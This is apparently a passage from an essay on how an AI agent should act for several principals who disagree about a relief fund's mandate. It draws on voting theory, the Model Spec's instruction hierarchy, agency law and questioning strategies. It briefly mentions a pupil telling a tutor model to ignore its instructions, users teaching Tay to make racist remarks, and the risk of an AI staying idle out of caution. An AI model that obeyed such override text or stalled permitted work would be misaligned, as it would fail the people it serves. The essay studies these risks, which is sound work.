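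If the members were instead dividing the money among three groups, and each cared only about its own group, majority rule would never settle on a division. Equal thirds would lose to a plan that gave half to the poor, half to flood zones and nothing to the sick. The health organisation could then win over one of the other two members by offering more than half the money for its group, and that plan could be beaten in the same way.

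Arrow's theorem also covers only methods that start from rankings. The economist Amartya Sen showed that the result changes once a method may use some comparisons between people, as *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) notes. Such a method can use the sum of the scores or the lowest score. But the members then have to justify the comparisons, and the rescaling example shows how much the outcome can depend on them.

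### Why members may gain by misreporting

The bank scored F at 3. If it falsely reports 1, F's sum falls from 18 to 16 and P wins with 17. The bank then gets the option it values at 10 instead of the one it values at 3.

The disaster agency could respond by raising its score for the split from 5 to 7, which would give S the highest sum. But the bank could go further and report 10 for P and 0 for everything else. If the health organisation stayed honest, P would then have at least 17 points whatever the agency did, while S could reach at most 16 and F at most 15.

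The other score-based rules are no safer from misreporting. Under the lowest-score rule, the agency gets F by lowering its score for the split from 5 to 2. Under the Nash product, lowering it to 3 is enough.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2023) states their theorem for rules that choose a single winner from voters' rankings of at least three options. If every option can win under some set of rankings, and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, then the rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins. The theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking and that the rule involves no randomness.

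The AI can't solve the problem by asking members for something more detailed than rankings, such as scores from 0 to 100 or essays. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved a broader result about any procedure in which people's actions determine an outcome. If the procedure has at least three possible outcomes and everyone always has a best action that doesn't depend on what the others do, then one person can force any of those outcomes.

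Still, the theorems show only that some member will gain from lying in some situation. Under majority rule in this example, the agency can't prevent P from winning, even by lying, because the other two members both rank it first. There are also several ways around the theorems, each with a drawback.

One way to prevent strategic voting is to offer only two options, so that no member gains by voting against its own favourite. Whoever picks the two options then has most of the power. Another way relies on single-peaked preferences, meaning that each member has an ideal outcome and likes other outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. Each member names the share of the money that it wants to go to poor districts, and the AI takes the median. A member who wants more than the median can't raise it by naming an even higher share. This method works only while the members disagree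 along a single dimension.

A third way is to pick a member at random and do what it wants. Given the scores above, P would win two times in three and F once in three. No member has a reason to lie, but the method does poorly on predictability because two copies of the AI could reach opposite results from the same facts.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that more is possible if preferences have a simple structure. Suppose a member's score for the whole programme is the sum of its scores for many separate decisions, such as whether to help each village. The AI can then hold a separate vote on each village. Members do best by voting honestly, because a vote records only which side a member is on and exaggerating can't give it more weight. The assumption is doubtful for the relief fund, because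 its budget is fixed and helping one village leaves less for the next. Separate votes on connected questions can also produce contradictory answers, as happened with the clinics.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that picking a member at random can, in the worst case, lose nearly all of the group's possible benefit. This can happen when a few people care a great deal about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite. The worst case didn't occur in their four sets of real choices, which included kidney allocation and food donation, and the loss was limited. The relief fund looks more at risk, because the health organisation's mild preference tips a majority vote to P, which the agency scores at 0.

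As a remedy, they suggest maximising the sum while guaranteeing every member a minimum score. If the minimum is 2, the AI must reject P, and F wins. If it is 4, the AI must also reject F, which the bank scores at 3, leaving only the split. Raising the minimum from 2 to 4 therefore changes where the money goes. Wojtowicz and colleagues say they don't address who should make such choices.

Methods that learn preferences from data look worse. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study training in which several people compare a model's outputs. They find that one strategic person can ruin the result almost completely by exaggerating about a feature nobody cares about. Without further assumptions, any method that makes lying pointless can guarantee at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit, where *k* is the number of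 people. With three members, that is a third. Their proposed fix estimates each person's preferences separately and takes the median. It needs extra assumptions, and it approaches the best result only as the number of people and the amount of data grow. This limits its use for the relief fund, which has three members and is unlikely to add many more.

### Learning from what the members do

An AI could watch how members behave instead of asking them for scores. Researchers study this approach with assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes the usual version, in which a human and an assistant pursue the same reward but only the human knows what it is. The human has good reason to teach clearly, because the assistant will use whatever it learns on the human's behalf. *AssistanceZero* scales these games to around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance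 Games* (2026) adds efficient methods for both players. But both works study games with only one human.

Fickinger and colleagues introduced a version with several humans in a July 2020 workshop paper, and Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) developed it that December in a second paper with the same main title. A robot serves *N* people. Each person *i* has a private reward *Rᵢ* and demonstrates some behaviour, *τᵢ*. The robot observes all the demonstrations and acts to maximise a combination of the rewards, usually their sum. But each person wants the robot to maximise their own reward, so when their aims differ, a person may have reason to give a misleading demonstration.

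Fickinger and colleagues show how a person can best misrepresent their preferences to a robot that uses a common learning method and ends up imitating the average of the demonstrations. To make the average equal a target, the person demonstrates *N* times the target minus the sum of the others' demonstrations, where *N* is the number of people demonstrating. Suppose the bank wants half the money to go to poor districts, while each of the other two members behaves as if it wanted 30 per cent. If the bank is honest, the average is about 37 per cent. If it behaves as if it wanted 90 per cent (three times 50, minus 60), the average is exactly 50. The calculation is quick even in large problems, so the members can't rely on manipulation being too difficult.

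Whether a person benefits from lying depends on who else is involved. In a small simulated world, one person did best by being honest when paired with one partner and by misleading the robot when paired with another.

Their remedy is to learn only from behaviour that has real consequences for the person who demonstrates it. They call this a "collegial" mechanism. Person *i* now chooses a demonstration to maximise

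*β · Rᵢ(τᵢ) + the expected value of Rᵢ(what the robot does)*

where *β* is how much the person cares about the direct results of the demonstration, compared with the robot's later action. Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M*. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if *β* is greater than *M*, nobody gains by adjusting their behaviour to what others do, whatever method the robot uses. Roughly speaking, a misleading demonstration costs the person more than the robot could ever give back.

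Fickinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with Tay, a chatbot that learned from users' messages and that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where an obscene message has consequences for its sender.

For the relief fund, each member could spend its own money on a pilot project, and the AI could learn from the pilots. A bank that cares about poverty won't spend its own budget on embankments just to sway the AI. But with scores from 0 to 10, the guarantee needs *β* above 10, so each member would have to care more than ten times as much about its pilot as about what the fund does with 70 million dollars. In the simulated world, honesty became the best choice only when *β* was above about 100. Smaller values still help. In a vote among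 three people on three options, setting *β* to 1 cuts the share of possible preferences that leave room for manipulation from a third to a ninth, but even then the pilot has to matter as much to the member as the fund does.

A rich member can also afford a misleading pilot more easily than a poor one. Pilots tend to show only each member's first choice, here P, F and P, so the AI would never learn that the split is everybody's second choice. Fickinger and colleagues recognise this second problem and propose a more active method, in which the robot lets people act in turn and rewards each person only for actions they haven't chosen before, so that they gradually reveal a full ranking.

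### Voting on what was agreed

A pilot project shows what the bank wants, but it is very weak evidence of what the bank agreed to when it adopted the mandate. The same is true of the scores. How good F is and whether the mandate allows it are different questions, and the health organisation could honestly believe that F is not very good but that the mandate allows it.

The difference matters because a vote can serve a different purpose in each case. Suppose the AI needs to know whether the delegates agreed, when they signed, that some of the money must reach each member's group. This is a question of fact, and a delegate can misremember the answer.

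For questions like this, a majority can be more reliable than any one voter. The Marquis de Condorcet explained why in 1785 with what is now called his jury theorem. It applies when an odd number of voters, at least three, face a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, more than a half but less than one, and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. That likelihood approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. Three such delegates who are each right 70 per cent of the time will produce a correct majority about 78 per cent of the time.

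The conditions are strict, and the fund's members probably don't meet them. If each delegate is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 35 per cent of the time. Delegates who have all read the same faulty minutes will make the same mistake. Each delegate also has an interest in the answer, so the bank's delegate may sincerely remember whatever helps the bank. The AI should give more weight to a recollection that goes against the speaker's interest. If the bank says that the money was meant to reach flood victims too, that is stronger evidence than the same claim from the disaster agency.

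The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists. If the members agreed only on the wording of a sentence, two delegates who "remember" agreeing on a definition can outvote the third, even though no such agreement took place. Even when the majority is correct, its vote is evidence of an agreement and can't replace one, for the same reason that two members can't bind the third by announcing what "vulnerable" means.

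Halpern and colleagues describe a similar confusion in AI training. The standard methods treat people's conflicting judgments as noisy observations of one truth, which suits tasks where evaluators mostly agree. When people disagree because they hold different values, the same calculation settles the conflict between them, but the result looks like a measurement. The AI can reduce this risk by asking members separately what the mandate means and what they prefer, and by asking for reasons for each answer about the mandate. A member can still present a preference as a reading, but must then support that reading from the text.

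### Whether combining preferences replaces the mandate

Suppose all three members come to love football and score a new stadium at 10. The stadium then wins under every rule in the table, with a sum of 30 and a Nash product of 512, and no member prefers any other option, but it has nothing to do with vulnerable people. The objection is that the members gave the AI a text to carry out, and if it instead does whatever scores best with them at the time, the text no longer affects what it does.

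This approach assumes what Sen calls welfarism, the view that the goodness of an outcome depends only on how much utility each person gets from it. A promise, a right or a signed mandate then counts only if it affects somebody's utility. That may be tolerable for friends choosing a restaurant, but it is a poor fit for an agent whose authority comes from a document. For example, *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) considers an AI that acts for several principals and looks for the strategy with the highest total payoff. The model can allow for principals who value the future differently, but it has no way to represent an instruction that they adopted together.

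The reply is that the AI should combine preferences only to choose among readings that the text allows. It first applies the treaty rules, which exclude the stadium. If P, S and F all remain, the members have left open a choice that somebody has to make. It is better for the AI to use their views, because relying on its own taste would be slippage.

This seems right, but it gives the first step a lot of influence over the result. If the AI decides that F is too generous to people who only live near a river and removes it, P wins the sum by 17 to 16. An AI that favours one option could make it win by reading the text strictly in one place and loosely in another. The AI should therefore publish its list of permitted options, with reasons, before it sees any scores.

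The reply also leaves open who authorised the rule. A mandate to protect vulnerable people contains no instruction to add up scores. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), which models one AI that serves several users, assumes each user's weight is set from outside and leaves the general problem of combining preferences to future work. The relief fund's AI can't use that approach, because nobody outside the coalition is entitled to set the weights.

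The members can choose a rule themselves, and they will find this easier before they know the scores, when none of them can be sure which rule will favour it. They have good reason to avoid a plain sum, which rewards exaggeration and needs a common scale that they don't have. Majority rule is simple and harder to manipulate here, but the bank and the health organisation could use it to shut out the disaster agency every year. For members of equal standing, the lowest-score rule seems the best of the five. They don't have to settle beforehand what happens if they fail to agree, and anyone can check the result in a minute. But the rule still compares one member's scores with another's, and the agency could still cheat by giving the split a falsely low score. The members could make that harder by giving written reasons for each score and all submitting at the same time.

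If the members adopt a rule for combining their readings, they will have a procedure for deciding together who counts as vulnerable, which they lacked at the start. By Bernheim and Whinston's reasoning about stockholders, they would then act as one principal toward the AI on that question as well as on the wording of the mandate.

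## Letting rank, the latest instruction or an appointed interpreter decide

Scores and votes are useful only if the members agree on how to combine them, and an AI may have to start work before they have agreed. It could then use a simpler rule and obey whoever ranks highest or whoever spoke last. If the mandate names someone to settle its meaning, the AI could ask that person. Under any of these rules, the AI relies on someone else to decide and doesn't have to weigh the readings itself.

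### Rank in OpenAI's Model Spec

AI companies already need a rule for conflicting instructions, because the company, the business that builds a product on its model, and the person using the product may want different things. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) assigns every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one.

| Level | Source of the instructions |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec, which no message can change |
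| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or messages it adds to a conversation |
| Developer | The business or person building a product on the model |
| User | The person using the product |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec, such as those on style, which a user can override just by implication |

Web pages, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a proper instruction grants it. The table follows the October 2025 edition. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and the main changes concern teenage users and how models should handle false premises. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the levels.

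To apply the levels, a model gathers every instruction that may be relevant and drops any that conflicts with the wording or evident intent of a higher one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has set up an algebra tutor that may give hints but not solutions, and a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The tutor should keep giving hints. It should also generally refuse to let someone at a lower level direct how it applies an instruction from a higher one, so it should still withhold the solution if the pupil argues that a full solution is the best hint.

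The relief fund's members are equals, so the AI can't use rank to decide which of them to follow. Rank could still give one of them an advantage by accident. Suppose the bank, which has the best computing department, offers to set the system up. Its staff write the developer message and include the bank's view of who is vulnerable, while the other two members send their requests as users. A model that follows the Model Spec will then put the bank's reading first, although nobody agreed to that.

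The coalition can prevent this by putting only jointly adopted text in the developer message and having every member write as a user. No member can then override the mandate by email. But the higher-ranking text is still the sentence about "the most vulnerable people", and the members still have equal rank as users, so this arrangement doesn't help the AI divide the disputed 70 million dollars.

### When OpenAI wants a model to stop or ask

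If two root-level principles conflict, OpenAI wants the model to default to inaction. That makes sense at the root level, where most of the rules are prohibitions and a model that does nothing will usually break none of them. But the relief fund's mandate requires action. If the AI defaulted to inaction whenever the fund's members disagreed, any member could freeze the disputed money by announcing a contrary reading, and the member that minded delay least would have the most bargaining power.

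OpenAI tells models to interpret unclear instructions by considering the intent and context as well as the literal words. Models must not pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. For example, a model may suggest how a user could patch up a quarrel with a colleague, but it may not write to the colleague on its own initiative. If the intent remains unclear, the model should give an answer that works under several interpretations, or make a safe guess, and state its assumptions or ask a question where appropriate. When it acts in the world, it should minimize irreversible harm.

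This is good advice for an assistant with one user. The relief fund's AI can follow the parts about being cautious and stating assumptions, but the institutions that gave it the mandate may have no joint intent for it to find.

OpenAI's rules on long tasks fit a coalition better. The model and the user first agree on which sub-goals it may pursue, what it may spend and when it must pause. They must also set a time limit, after which the model stops until there is a new agreement. The model can't exceed these limits even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest, and only the original user or developer can approve a change. In the relief fund, the "original user" would have to mean all three members together. The arrangement would then resemble a UN mandate that lapses unless the Security Council renews it.

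### The latest instruction

Under OpenAI's rules, when two messages at the same level conflict, the later one overrides the earlier, so a user who asks for a hotel near the station and then for one by the beach should get one by the beach. Lawyers have a similar maxim for legislation, *lex posterior derogat legi priori*, meaning that a later law overrides an earlier one.

DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, explains why following the latest instruction suits a single principal. DeMott, who led the drafting of the current American restatement of agency law, describes an agent as an extension of the principal. The principal can send new instructions at any time, and the agent must interpret them as the principal would wish at the time the agent decides how to act. The most recent instruction is usually the best evidence of those wishes.

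The maxim also works for a parliament, even though its members change, because the later statute comes from the same institution by the same procedure. Without the maxim, a majority from fifty years ago could bind the present one.

Messages from different members of a coalition don't have this continuity. If the disaster agency writes on Monday and the bank contradicts it on Tuesday, neither institution has changed its position.

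Suppose the relief fund's AI pays out the disputed money in ten monthly instalments of 7 million, at noon on the last day of each month, and gives each instalment to the group named in the latest message. In January the bank writes on the 3rd, the health organisation on the 10th and the disaster agency on the 28th, so flood districts get the money. In February the bank waits until the last morning and the money goes to cash grants, which leaves the embankment that the agency started in January half built. By April all three are sending their messages in the final minute before noon, and whichever has the fastest connection wins. If the bank wins eight months out of ten, it directs 56 million of the 70 million.

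Changing the deadline would only change when the institutions race to send the last message, and obeying the earliest message would reward haste instead. Obeying the latest message is also unpredictable, because a copy of the AI in a field office with a bad connection might receive the same messages in a different order from another copy and fund different groups.

The AI can still let a later text override an earlier one when both have the same author. A new message from the bank replaces the bank's previous one, and a new letter from all three members replaces whatever it contradicts in the mandate. Article 30 of the Vienna Convention limits the priority of later treaties in much the same way. If all the parties to a treaty join a later one on the same subject, the earlier treaty applies only where the two are compatible. If only some of them join, the earlier treaty still governs their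 dealings with those that stayed out. This is another reason two members of the fund can't redefine "vulnerable" for the third.

### What agency law says about several principals

American agency law allows several people, called coprincipals, to appoint one agent for the same matter. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the main rules. An agent must comply with all lawful instructions from the principal, but the rules don't specify which of two contradictory instructions to follow.

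The closest provision covers an agent who acts for several principals in a transaction between them, such as a broker who represents both buyer and seller. The agent must deal fairly and in good faith with each principal, and must tell each about the others and about anything else that would reasonably affect that principal's judgment. The relief fund's members aren't trading with one another, so the provision applies only by analogy, but the AI should adopt the duty to disclose. If the bank calls to ask the AI to bring forward the cash grants, the AI should tell the other two members about the call, which might discourage the bank from making another.

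*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies agency law to AI systems and cites the restatement's official comments, where one way to handle conflicting interests is to obtain the consent of all the principals. Kolt thinks this would be highly impractical for a popular AI system with thousands or millions of principals. It is quite practical with three institutions, but it fails if any of them refuses.

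### Whether a duty of impartiality helps

Trust law is more useful, because trustees often manage property for people whose interests conflict. A trustee must be loyal to the beneficiaries, which rules out self-dealing, and impartial among them. Schwarcz (2010), in *Fiduciaries with Conflicting Obligations*, warns that the duty of impartiality developed around gifts, such as family trusts, and does not necessarily govern commercial arrangements. He also shows that it may do little to resolve conflicts among beneficiaries.

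One of his cases began when Orion Finance Corporation, an investment vehicle, defaulted during the financial crisis. The senior investors, who were first in line for repayment, wanted the trustee to foreclose on its assets at once. At the collapsed prices of the time, a sale would have raised barely enough to repay them and left nothing for the junior investors, who wanted to wait for a recovery. Neither the contract nor the law on foreclosure gave a clear answer. In 2008 an English court held that the senior investors had no right to direct the trustee, because it held the assets for everyone. The trustee was "not the mere agent of the creditors" and had to use its own discretion. The court didn't try to tell it how. (Schwarcz had been an expert witness for the institutions on the junior side.)

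An agent in this position may act to protect itself. Schwarcz describes companies that collected payments on bundles of mortgages and had agreed to act in the investors' best interests. If a homeowner fell behind, the company could often recover more by easing the loan's terms than by seizing the house. But lowering the interest rate hurt the investors who were entitled to the interest, and reducing the debt hurt those entitled to the principal, so companies that wanted to avoid blame foreclosed. By Schwarcz's account, this could leave the investors as a whole with less money, and it put people out of their homes. He also cites a study suggesting that at least some foreclosures made economic sense.

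The relief fund's AI could make a similar mistake if it left the disputed money in the account, or split it into exact thirds every month, so that no member could accuse it of favouritism. An impartial agent may give one group more than another if it has considered all three and can explain the difference.

Treating the AI as a trustee raises two problems. First, beneficiaries don't normally give a trustee orders. DeMott contrasts agents with fiduciaries who act in place of the people they serve and pursue those people's best interests. If the AI takes on a trustee's discretion, the members lose some of the control that made them principals. Second, it's unclear who the beneficiaries are. The bank, the disaster agency and the health organisation are the members, but the people in the region will live in the rebuilt houses and be treated in the clinics. An AI that is impartial among the members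 balances their three readings of the mandate, while one that is impartial among the people compares their needs, whichever member speaks for them. The mandate names the people, which is a reason to prefer comparing needs, but the AI then has to decide for itself whose need is greatest.

### An interpreter named in the text

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the company's written rules to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs "interpretive machinery" and explicit rulings. OpenAI can provide these itself, and its staff can revise the text when they find that reasonable interpretations of it lead to different behaviour. The relief fund's mandate has three authors, who can't revise any of it until they agree.

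The founders of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency, anticipated this problem. Article XXIX of the IMF's Articles of Agreement sends questions of interpretation between members, or between a member and the IMF, to the Executive Board, which runs the IMF's daily business. Any member can appeal within three months to the Board of Governors, on which every member has a seat. A committee on interpretation then considers the question, and its decision stands unless governors with 85 per cent of the total votes overturn it. While the appeal is pending, the IMF may act on the Executive Board's ruling.

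This differs from an authentic interpretation because the Executive Board didn't write the Articles. Its rulings count because the governments agreed in advance that they would, so a member that loses the argument has no ground to complain that it never consented.

An appointed interpreter could therefore decide how to compare the destitute family on the dry hillside with the bedridden pensioner, which the AI couldn't do using the treaty rules. She can choose an answer that the mandate's words allow, without having to prove that the mandate already contained it. For example, she could rule that the fund should rank people by how long they would take to recover from losing their home. Another interpreter might have ruled differently, but the AI and every copy of it can act on her ruling.

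### Capture and delay

A danger of appointing an interpreter is that one party may control it. The IMF's Executive Board, for example, rules on disputes in which the IMF is a party. Votes depend largely on each country's financial stake, and the United States can by itself block decisions that require an 85 per cent majority.

The United States used the procedure almost at once. When Congress approved American membership in 1945, in the Bretton Woods Agreements Act, it instructed the country's representatives to obtain an official interpretation of how far the IMF could lend for purposes such as relief and reconstruction. If the interpretation allowed too much, they were to propose an amendment. In September 1946 the Executive Board ruled that the IMF could use its resources only for temporary help with certain payment deficits. The Articles already excluded relief and reconstruction, so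 the ruling doesn't prove that the United States had captured the Board. But a small country could hardly have been as confident of getting the interpretation it wanted.

For the relief fund, much depends on who gets the job:

- If the bank is the interpreter, the members have adopted the bank's reading with extra paperwork.
- A committee of the three members' delegates, deciding by majority, lets any two shut out the third. The third would at least have agreed to that risk.
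- An outsider, such as a retired judge, has no programme of her own to fund. But if the members can reappoint her, she has a reason to please two of them, so a single fixed term is safer.
- The AI would be the fastest, but it would be ruling on its own powers, much as the UN mission in Kosovo did.

The members could also let each institution interpret the mandate in its own field. Somebody would still have to decide which field a question belongs to, such as whether building a clinic on stilts in a flood zone is a medical matter.

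Delay is easier to deal with, and the IMF's rule about pending appeals shows how. The AI could send the interpreter a proposed reading with reasons, and she would have a week to answer, or a day in an emergency. If she missed the deadline, the AI could act on its proposal, but only through spending that the members could still halt. For example, it could hire boats, but work on the embankment would have to wait.

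An interpreter can also rewrite a text while claiming to explain it. The World Trade Organization's founding agreement requires three-quarters of members to approve an official interpretation and forbids them to use one to get around the rules on amendments. The relief fund's members could set a similar limit. If the interpreter ruled that a football stadium protects the most vulnerable, the AI should take the ruling back to the members before paying for construction. It should do this only when a ruling clearly changes the text, because reviewing every ruling would make the AI the interpreter again.

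### Why the mandate should name the interpreter

The mandate itself should name an interpreter because, as with a voting rule, the best time to choose one is before the members know whom the choice will favour. Once the AI has asked about the shopkeeper by the river, each member will judge the candidates by how each candidate is likely to rule on shopkeepers.

The relief fund's members, however, already know that they disagree about "vulnerable", and the bank will worry about a candidate for interpreter who has spent thirty years in flood defence. The members may also have left the mandate without an interpreter so that they could decide the question themselves. A record that they discussed and dropped a clause appointing one would suggest this.

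If the mandate names no interpreter, the AI shouldn't appoint one or treat the member with the most expertise as one. It can ask the members to add a clause, preferably in the first week, while nearly all the money is unspent. The clause should name the interpreter, set deadlines, and specify who can appeal and what the AI may do while it waits for a decision. If one member refuses, the AI still has no interpreter, but it has learned that this member would rather leave the question open than risk a decision against it.

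## Acting only on common ground, and asking about the rest

An AI whose mandate names no interpreter can still act on common ground, the set of actions that every member's reading permits. Under the common-ground rule, the AI takes only those actions and asks the members about everything else. The relief fund's AI would spend 30 million dollars on people who are poor, ill and living on a flood plain, and ask the three members what to do with the other 70 million.

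### What every reading permits

If *A₁*, *A₂* and *A₃* are the sets of actions that the three readings permit, the common ground is their overlap, *A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃*. The AI has to test the whole action against each reading, because the members may agree on whom to help but disagree on how. For example, all three may recognise a household as among the most vulnerable, while the disaster agency denies that a clinic would protect it. Providing the clinic is then outside the common ground, though providing a raised house with clean water might be inside it.

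Requiring unanimous approval avoids the contradiction that majority voting produced over the clinics. The clinics pass only if all three members accept that the residents are among the most vulnerable and that clinics would protect them. Anyone who accepts both premises also accepts the conclusion, so the AI gets the same answer whether it counts votes on the premises or on the conclusion.

Acting only on common ground also does well on fidelity and predictability. No member can complain that the AI went beyond that member's reading of the mandate, and two copies of the AI with the same list of readings should approve the same spending. But a member can shrink the common ground by narrowing its reading. If the bank announced after signing that only the poorest twentieth of the population count as poor, the undisputed spending might fall from 30 million to 12 million. The AI should therefore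 work from readings that the members put in writing at the start, and treat a later, narrower one as a proposal that the other two can reject.

### In doubt, the milder reading

Lawyers have an older tie-breaker, *in dubio mitius* ("in doubt, the milder"), for doubts that the Vienna Convention's rules don't resolve. *In Dubio Mitius* (2021) defines it as a rule that an interpreter who is unsure what a provision means should adopt the reading that imposes the less demanding obligation.

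The WTO Appellate Body's *EC Hormones* report of 1998 applied it to a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. A trade agreement required governments to base their food-safety measures on international standards, and a lower panel had decided that "based on" meant "conform to". The Appellate Body disagreed, partly because it could not "lightly assume" that sovereign states had meant to accept the more onerous obligation. (The ban failed anyway, because the scientific studies didn't support it.)

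*In Dubio Mitius* defends the principle of that name by arguing that some questions of interpretation have no single permissible answer, even after a court has applied all the usual rules. In such cases, the court should limit a vague provision to the "normative core" it can deduce with enough certainty, because it has no authority to expand the law while states legitimately disagree. This argument fits the relief fund closely, since an AI has even less authority than a court to extend its principals' agreement.

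Most scholars reject the doctrine, and courts have limited its use. Pellet quotes a 1929 judgment that allowed it only where the parties' intention stayed doubtful "in spite of all pertinent considerations". In 2005, arbitrators at the Permanent Court of Arbitration considered it in a dispute over Belgium's right to a railway across Dutch territory. They pointed out that the Vienna Convention doesn't mention the doctrine, and that applying it too rigorously could defeat a treaty's main purpose. When the International Law Commission drafted the Convention, it had similarly concluded that good faith favours a reading that lets a treaty have its appropriate effects over one that doesn't.

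Reading a mandate narrowly also favors one side. In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice interpreted an 1858 treaty that gave Nicaragua sovereignty over a river and Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate it "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua translated this as "with articles of trade", which would exclude tourist boats, and Costa Rica as "for the purposes of commerce". Nicaragua argued that the right should be read narrowly because it limited Nicaragua's sovereignty. The court saw no reason to presume a restrictive reading, "any more than an extensive one", because each country's right limited the other's. *Restrictive Interpretation of Investment Treaties* (2020) similarly objects that restrictive interpretation discriminates against investors who sue governments, and it calls the appeal to sovereignty obsolete and illogical.

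Lawyers have also changed their minds about what deserves the benefit of the doubt. Crema (2010), in *Disappearance and New Sightings of Restrictive Interpretation(s)*, traces restrictive interpretation from the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, who wanted narrow readings of "odious" clauses, to courts that favoured state sovereignty, and then to courts that began to interpret sovereignty itself restrictively. Opinio Juris' *In Doubt Favour Nature* (2026) discusses a rule for environmental treaties that resolves any remaining doubt in nature's favour. Anyone who picks one of these tie-breakers is choosing between values. An AI that calls the least spending the "mildest" reading is also making such a choice, because that reading favours the bank's accountants over the destitute family on the hillside.

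Treaties also differ from the relief fund in that they leave each state free to act as it likes where they impose no obligation. No member can spend the fund's money alone, so the money stays in the account when the members' common ground ends.

### A veto for the narrowest reading

The main objection to the common-ground rule is that it gives the most restrictive member a veto and treats delay as neutral. Each member can block spending outside its own reading of the mandate by withholding agreement, and adding a fourth member could shrink the common ground but never expand it. OpenAI's default to inaction would have the same effect if applied to a coalition.

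Keeping the 70 million in the account indefinitely would also fail by the members' own standards, because the bank, the disaster agency and the health organisation each read the mandate as an order to spend the money on somebody. In the voting example, all three preferred an equal split to leaving the money unspent, but the common-ground rule forbids the split because each member thinks some of the money would go to the wrong people.

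The members lose fairly little by waiting, since their staff are paid and housed whatever happens. The losses fall on people outside the negotiations, such as the shopkeeper if the river rises or the pensioner if her medicine runs out. An AI that counted only members' complaints would underestimate the harm its caution causes.

Still, acting without agreement also harms people. If the AI spends all 70 million on embankments, it can't later buy the pensioner's medicine. The objection is right that waiting does harm, but that doesn't entitle the AI to choose among the groups.

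### Deadlines, reversible steps and a fallback

Members can shorten the delay by setting a deadline for their joint answer to a question, such as sixty days. The deadline achieves little unless the mandate also specifies what the AI may do if the members miss it.

While it waits, the AI can take steps that keep several answers possible. It could pay a builder a small fee to hold the price of an embankment for six months, or rent a mobile clinic by the month. Neither step is strictly within the common ground, and even a reversible step spends money the fund won't get back, so the members should approve a modest budget for such steps in advance.

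Research on limiting the side effects of AI systems supports keeping options open. In one approach, designers penalise an agent for actions that change how well it could pursue other goals, so it avoids closing off possibilities without a good reason. The approach was meant for an agent with one designer, but a similar argument applies to several principals. If they strike a bargain and the agent uses up its other options by specialising completely in carrying it out, they will have little left to renegotiate over when they gain resources or change their minds. Preserving options makes later trades possible, and everyone may gain from those. Complete specialisation may be fine if the principals never deal with each other again.

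If the fund's AI spent the first year training field workers who could run either a cash programme or a vaccination campaign, the bank and the health organisation could still trade concessions in the second year. This argument depends on the members renegotiating and the options lasting. Unspent money preserves the members' options well enough, but next year may be too late for a child who needs an operation now. A heavy penalty on closing off options could also make the AI so cautious that it did almost nothing, which brings back the problem of delay.

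The best reply is a fallback agreed in advance, because it gives the AI both the authority to act and a date for acting. For example, the members could agree in the mandate that if they don't answer within sixty days, the AI will release 10 million each quarter, split equally among the three groups. They would keep control of whatever it hadn't yet released and could replace the arrangement at any time by agreeing on something else.

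They may never do so. On the scores in the voting example, the disaster agency would refuse to give up an equal split for the all-poor plan, and the bank would refuse to give it up for the all-flood plan. Without the fallback, the bank might have accepted the all-flood plan to avoid leaving the money unspent. A fallback therefore changes who has bargaining power and can easily become permanent, so the members should choose one they could accept for the life of the fund.

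### When a question is worth asking

The common-ground rule sends every disputed matter back to the members, but questions take time and some aren't worth it. With one principal, the AI can compare the cost of a question with the mistake it might prevent. Let *p* be the chance that the AI's best reading is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of asking, including the delay. If the AI acts at once, its expected loss is *(1 − p)L*. A correct answer removes that loss, so asking pays if

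*(1 − p)L > c*

Suppose *p* is 0.6, *L* is 10 million dollars and *c* is 1.5 million. Asking costs 1.5 million and prevents an expected loss of 4 million, so the AI should ask.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) develops a more general version for AI agents with one user. The agent assigns probabilities to what the user might want and simulates the user's likely answers to several closed questions. A question's value is how much better the agent expects to do after hearing the answer than by acting now. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking, then asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive.

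In tests on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. One test mixed guessing animals, worth 1 point each, with diagnosing diseases, worth 10. With 0.01 points deducted per question, the method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for an agent that kept asking until its confidence reached the best fixed threshold. A fixed threshold requires the same confidence for both tasks, even though a wrong diagnosis forfeits ten times as many points.

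A coalition is harder to question because its members may not reply jointly. If *q* is the chance that they do, the expected gain from asking falls to *q(1 − p)L*. With *q* at 0.3, the gain is 1.2 million, which is less than the 1.5 million cost of asking. The gain exceeds the cost only if *q* is above 0.375.

This calculation makes several assumptions:

- One reading is right, so *p* means something. If the members agreed on a sentence and nothing else, it may not.
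- A joint answer is correct, and the AI follows it.
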